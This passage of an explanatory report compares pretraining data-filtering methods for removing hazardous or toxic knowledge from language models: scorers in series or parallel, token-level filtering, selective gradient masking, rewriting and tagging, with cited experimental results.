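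In the next table, two scorers each have the invented score distribution used earlier, and the corpus has ten trillion tokens and a prevalence of 0.1%. "In parallel" means that the developer removes a text if either scorer flags it.

| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Benign tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer, threshold 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 100 billion |
| Series, thresholds 0.3 and 0.5, identical scores | 95% | 1% | 100 billion |
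| Series, thresholds 0.3 and 0.5, unrelated errors | 94% | 0.1% | 10 billion |
| Parallel, both thresholds 0.7, unrelated errors | 98% | 0.2% | 20 billion |

Two different scorers in parallel at a high threshold catch more harmful text than one scorer at 0.5 and remove a fifth as much benign text, because few harmful texts escape both. Real scorers' errors partly overlap, since near-domain text is hard for most of them. In O'Brien and colleagues' final training stage, the classifier released almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged, but nobody measured how many of those were harmful. A developer can measure h₂ and f₂ by labelling a random sample of what the first filter flags.

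In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 with both a small fine-tuned classifier and a prompted language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and kept the higher rating. They wanted high recall and accepted that the pair overrated more harmless pages than the small classifier alone.

Large models also make mistakes. LLaMA 3.1-8B, another scorer the team tried, rated an article about a student's automatic sunglasses 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation. The article opened with a joke about the earth burning up. A cruder scorer might well have cleared it. If so, a series arrangement would have kept the article, while a parallel one would have removed it.

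Running filters in series also makes a compute-intensive scorer practical. If the first stage flags a share s₁ of the text, and the two scorers use c₁ and c₂ units of computation per token, the average per token is c₁ + s₁c₂. Scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. Scoring the whole corpus with a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 7% as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter model on it for one epoch. If a low-compute first stage clears 90% of the text, the total falls to about 0.7% plus the first stage's computation.

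Maini and colleagues trained small models, with 1.7 billion parameters. Running the same 7-billion-parameter scorer over a text takes more computation than training a model of that size on it once. With more epochs, scoring takes up a smaller share of the total computation, since each document needs only one score.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter can remove an entire page about farming because of one paragraph on animal disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests filtering individual tokens instead, again with medicine as the target. The paper's document filter removed about as much benign text as medical text, and it also missed a lot of medicine. It flagged 18% of pages, but 37% were more than one-tenth medical, so at least 19% passed despite containing that much medicine. Judging each token separately can reduce both the benign text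 removed and the medical text missed.

Getting labels is the hard part, because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They had one language model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones, which left 600. They labelled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

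Running this procedure on a whole corpus would cost too much, so the researchers used it to train a smaller classifier. It combines a model that reads text forwards with one that reads it backwards, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or computing depending on the words around it. On FineWeb-Edu pages, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. The document classifier reached 0.941, but a page counts as correctly removed in that score even if half its tokens are benign, so comparing 0.941 with 0.894 doesn't show which filter keeps more benign text.

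The researchers treated flagged tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token as context for later words but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also skips training the model to predict the token, and replaces it with a blank placeholder. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medicine from the context. Removal prevents this but leaves holes in the text.

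The researchers compared token and document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text. They treat equal medical loss as equal recall, which is reasonable for a developer who cares about what the model learns rather than how many tokens the filter catches.

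The advantage grew with model size. The researchers measured it by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's computation to match document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth to match token removal.

The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the 30-fold one. The unfiltered models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, computation grows with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold difference therefore seems to require extending the curve well below the smallest model. Using loss as the measure also favours loss masking, because masking directly stops the model from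 being trained to predict the target tokens.

Other tests also favoured token filtering, but by smaller margins. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of those exams and on the medical parts of MMLU, while all the filtered models did equally well on other subjects. When the models answered medical questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model, and document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, so it reduces the damage to closely related subjects but doesn't eliminate it.

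For weapons knowledge, a developer may not find 600 suitable features in a small open model, so the researchers also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly worse. They also tried filtering only part of the training run, which would keep more text, but starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective.

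### Imprecise filters and larger models

Scorer quality matters a great deal at a fixed threshold. When the researchers flipped some token labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They argue that a very low threshold and a larger model can make up for this, because the model can still learn other subjects from the text that remains.

Their experiments partly support this. Filtering more tokens moved models closer to the ideal of knowing little medicine and much else, provided the models were large enough. But filtering more also made models worse at any given size, perhaps partly because they trained on fewer tokens. If a developer masks half of the tokens in a training run, the model learns to predict only half as many, unless the developer lengthens the run. According to the 2023 scaling law, halving the training tokens for a model with 521 million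 parameters would raise its loss by about 0.12, or 4%. That estimate doesn't account for any knowledge that the masked text contained.

The argument also depends on text being plentiful, as it was in this test. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model needed about 10 billion tokens, and even half of FineWeb-Edu is more than 60 times that.

Larger models are usually trained on more text, so a developer who follows this advice eventually runs out of new text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-baseline can train a model with 190 billion parameters without repetition, or 95 billion if a filter removes half the tokens. At the rate Meta used for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the limit is 2 billion parameters, or 1 billion after filtering. Beyond these limits, the developer has to repeat text, and repeating a fixed corpus harms larger models more. A very low threshold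 therefore suits a developer with both spare text and spare computing power.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) keep the flagged text in the training run but confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, and later delete that part. They call this selective gradient masking. A gradient is the adjustment that a training example would make to each parameter, and masking sets some of those adjustments to zero.

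In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units for the target subject. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

- Text that the classifier flags passes through the whole network but adjusts only the reserved parameters.
- A sample of text labelled benign trains the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
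- The remaining text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Masking does little to preserve benign text that the classifier wrongly flags. That text also trains only the reserved parameters, so deleting them discards most of what the model learned from it. Masking helps more with harmful text that the classifier misses. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise, unflagged text on the same subject mostly adjusts them too, and deleting them removes much of its effect. A developer could therefore set a higher threshold, flag less benign text and rely on masking to limit the damage from missed documents.

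Shilov and colleagues measured this on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unflagged. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leak of less than 1% of the unflagged amount. In effect, masking raised recall from 80% to 99.9%. Even with 40% of the Spanish unflagged, the leak stayed at or below 2% in their largest model (64 million parameters), though it was larger in smaller models.

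If the same leak applied to weapons knowledge, developers could set a much higher threshold. In the invented score distribution, a threshold of 0.7 misses 15% of harmful text and removes 10 billion benign tokens. With a 2% leak, the model would learn as much from that missed text as it would ordinarily learn from 0.3% of the harmful text. An ordinary filter with a threshold of 0.3 misses 1% of harmful text and removes about a trillion benign tokens. But the leak could be much larger for a real target, because hazardous and ordinary virology share most of their words, while Spanish and English do not.

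In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labeled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, since articles on those topics often contain some biology. All models trained for the same number of steps.

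The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss. A high figure means the method removed a lot of knowledge, and a negative one means the model did better than the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
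| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general subjects because the part of the token budget freed by filtering went to training on those subjects. Masking lacks this benefit because the flagged text still uses up training steps. The paper reports masking's general penalty as 5% in its detailed analysis and 6% in its summary of results.

Shilov and colleagues emphasise the trade-off between removing knowledge of biology and keeping knowledge of other subjects. Among models with the same loss on other subjects, the masked one knew the least biology. However, that comparison includes models partway through training. A developer with a fixed computing budget compares finished models, and the finished weak-filter model lost far less knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the masked one. Masking is better only if the biology that the weak filter leaves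 in the model is dangerous enough to justify losing more medicine and chemistry.

The general penalty also matters to a developer choosing between masking and an imprecise filter. Under the 2023 formula, a filter with a 10% false-positive rate removes about 1.3% of the effective data in a four-epoch run. Giving up 5% of the computation to masking is probably worse. Masking looks more attractive when the run has many epochs and the filter would have to remove a third of the corpus to reach the same recall.

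The masked model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with the unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model trained normally and then put through a method meant to erase the knowledge needed only 13 million. All of these tests measured loss in small models, and none measured whether a model could help someone do anything dangerous.

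Masking can also give a developer two models from one training run, because the reserved parameters hold the flagged knowledge until the developer deletes them. Vetted biologists could use the full version. Under the main experiment's settings, that version had learned little biology, and its penalty was 85%. Looser masking lowered the full version's penalty to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. With looser masking, the biologists could therefore still use the benign biology that the classifier wrongly flagged.

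### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues replaced most harmful text with safer versions. LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 in formats such as classroom lectures, keeping the facts and adding context. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, along with short articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

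The team then gave each model safety training, followed by ordinary training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model still answered.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
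| Pages rated 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same plus refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing every page rated above 0 made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found the opposite for medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, models trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Both results can be true, because a model only has to recognise an unfamiliar subject to refuse medical questions, but it needs examples to recognise rude or manipulative requests, which use familiar words.

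The general tests show little evidence that rewriting preserved knowledge. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks losing facts, but the average score fell by only 0.1 points. On TriviaQA, the most direct test of facts, the score was 35.2% with all text, 34.6% with safe pages only, and 33.0% with the rewritten pages added. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models also scored close to guessing on MMLU, so a larger model might show a clearer benefit.

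When flagged text is rewritten, the model still learns the information, but in a different tone and context. This suits toxic text, because facts such as those about a lynching are worth knowing and the harm lies in how a page presents them. It is the wrong approach for hazardous knowledge, because a laboratory method with a warning attached still teaches the method. Rewriting works well for false positives in both cases, provided the rewriting model makes few mistakes, because a wrongly flagged article stays in the training data with most of its content.

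Writing text with a model also takes a lot of computation. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 times as much computation to write a text as a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs to train on it once. If the model being trained has 32 billion parameters, writing the text takes about 8% as much computation as training on it once.

### Tagging harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful text in the training data and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence or line of code, depending on its score. After training, they started each output with the "good" tag, so the model produced the kind of text that had followed that tag in training. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

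In the toxic-language task, tagging lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the models did about as well on general tests as an ordinary one. Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, discarding the lowest-scoring documents and repeating the others to fill the same token budget. Filtering reduced unwanted output about as well as tagging. But in two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code, it lowered general ability more than any other method they tried, although it did better than tagging on a test of writing working programs. The experiment can't show how much of the loss in general ability came from the discarded text and how much from the repetition.

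Maini and colleagues used a similar idea in their full system. They inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text, with the markers amounting to 5% of the text's length. When the model writes, a search procedure discards the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. This lowered the attack success rate from 20% to about 8%. When they added the markers only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

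A false positive does little harm under tagging, because the model still trains on the whole text. But the model may avoid a harmless subject if documents about it often carried the warning. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase in refusals, although they mention a modest increase in their introduction.

A model trained on tagged text still learns the material the developer wanted to keep out. In Korbak and colleagues' tests, models trained with tags were much harder to provoke than ordinary ones, but their output was still getting worse after ten rounds of hostile prompts. Anyone who can download the model can also leave the "good" tag out of the prompt. Tagging is therefore better suited to reducing unwanted behaviour than to withholding weapons knowledge.

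A developer may not need to flag any text to improve a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues argue that their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems fit into an existing training mix without new algorithms or any obvious need to filter the rest, with a small loss of general ability. This approach doesn't work for hazardous knowledge, because adding good documents doesn't remove what a model has learned from dangerous ones.
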